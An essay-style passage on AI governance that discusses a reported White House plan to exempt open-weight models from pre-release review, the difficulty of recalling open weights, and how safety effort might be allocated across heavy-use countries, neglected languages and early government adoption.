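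The White House so far plans to leave open models out of its voluntary AI review, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing unnamed sources in American media, adds that the framework covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. Open-weight models could face review later if their abilities improve sharply.

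This order is hard to justify on safety grounds. Because nobody can recall open weights, testing them before release is more valuable than testing closed models. The best defence of the exemption is that American open models trail the leading closed models by months, so testers will often have examined similar abilities already. But testing a closed model's abilities doesn't show how easily someone can remove an open model's safeguards.

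According to Vercel, Claude Fable 5, a hosted model, returned in July 2026 after a three-week suspension under US export controls. No government could suspend downloaded copies of Kimi K3 in the same way. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that by October the US government had imposed no general ban on these models and was relying on support for American competitors and limits on government purchasing. Those measures may change which models Americans use, but they leave the weights available to everyone else.

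### Should effort follow heavy use?

The history of technology suggests that if AI reaches countries at almost the same time but people use it far more in some than in others, safety work should focus on the countries that use it most rather than those that get it first, because more requests mean more chances for something to go wrong.

The premises about arrival and unequal use both hold fairly well for people who are online, although the second depends on whether we count users or requests. About two thirds of AI users live in the Global South. But if each Northern user made four and a half times as many requests as each Southern user, the ratio that Anthropic's data imply for Canada and India, the South would account for only 31% of requests. The diffusion data can't settle which measure a funder should use, but one who gives every person equal weight would put most of the effort into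 the South, while one who counts requests would put most of it into the North.

The weakest premise is that an hour of safety work prevents the same amount of harm per request everywhere. Developers have already fixed many of the obvious problems in heavily used areas, because heavy use attracts paying customers and researchers. Suppose 95% of requests are in a major language, where 2% of answers are unsafe, and 5% are in a neglected one, where 30% are unsafe. Out of every 100 requests, there would be 1.9 unsafe answers in the major language and 1.5 in the neglected one. Halving the failure rate in either language would prevent a similar number of unsafe answers, but doing so might take only a few hundred good training examples in the neglected language and a research breakthrough in the major one.

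Countries with the most AI use also don't necessarily have the most attempted misuse. A small group in a country where few people use AI can do a great deal of damage to people anywhere, so the number of requests from a country is a poor guide to where safeguards against this kind of harm matter.

A model's first adoption can also deserve attention, even when almost nobody is using it yet, if early choices are hard to reverse. Nagle observes that companies refine a model and build more on top of it, which makes a later switch costly. A government that picks a base model for its schools or clinics may keep it for years, and thousands of people may come to depend on it. Testing a few candidates beforehand costs little.
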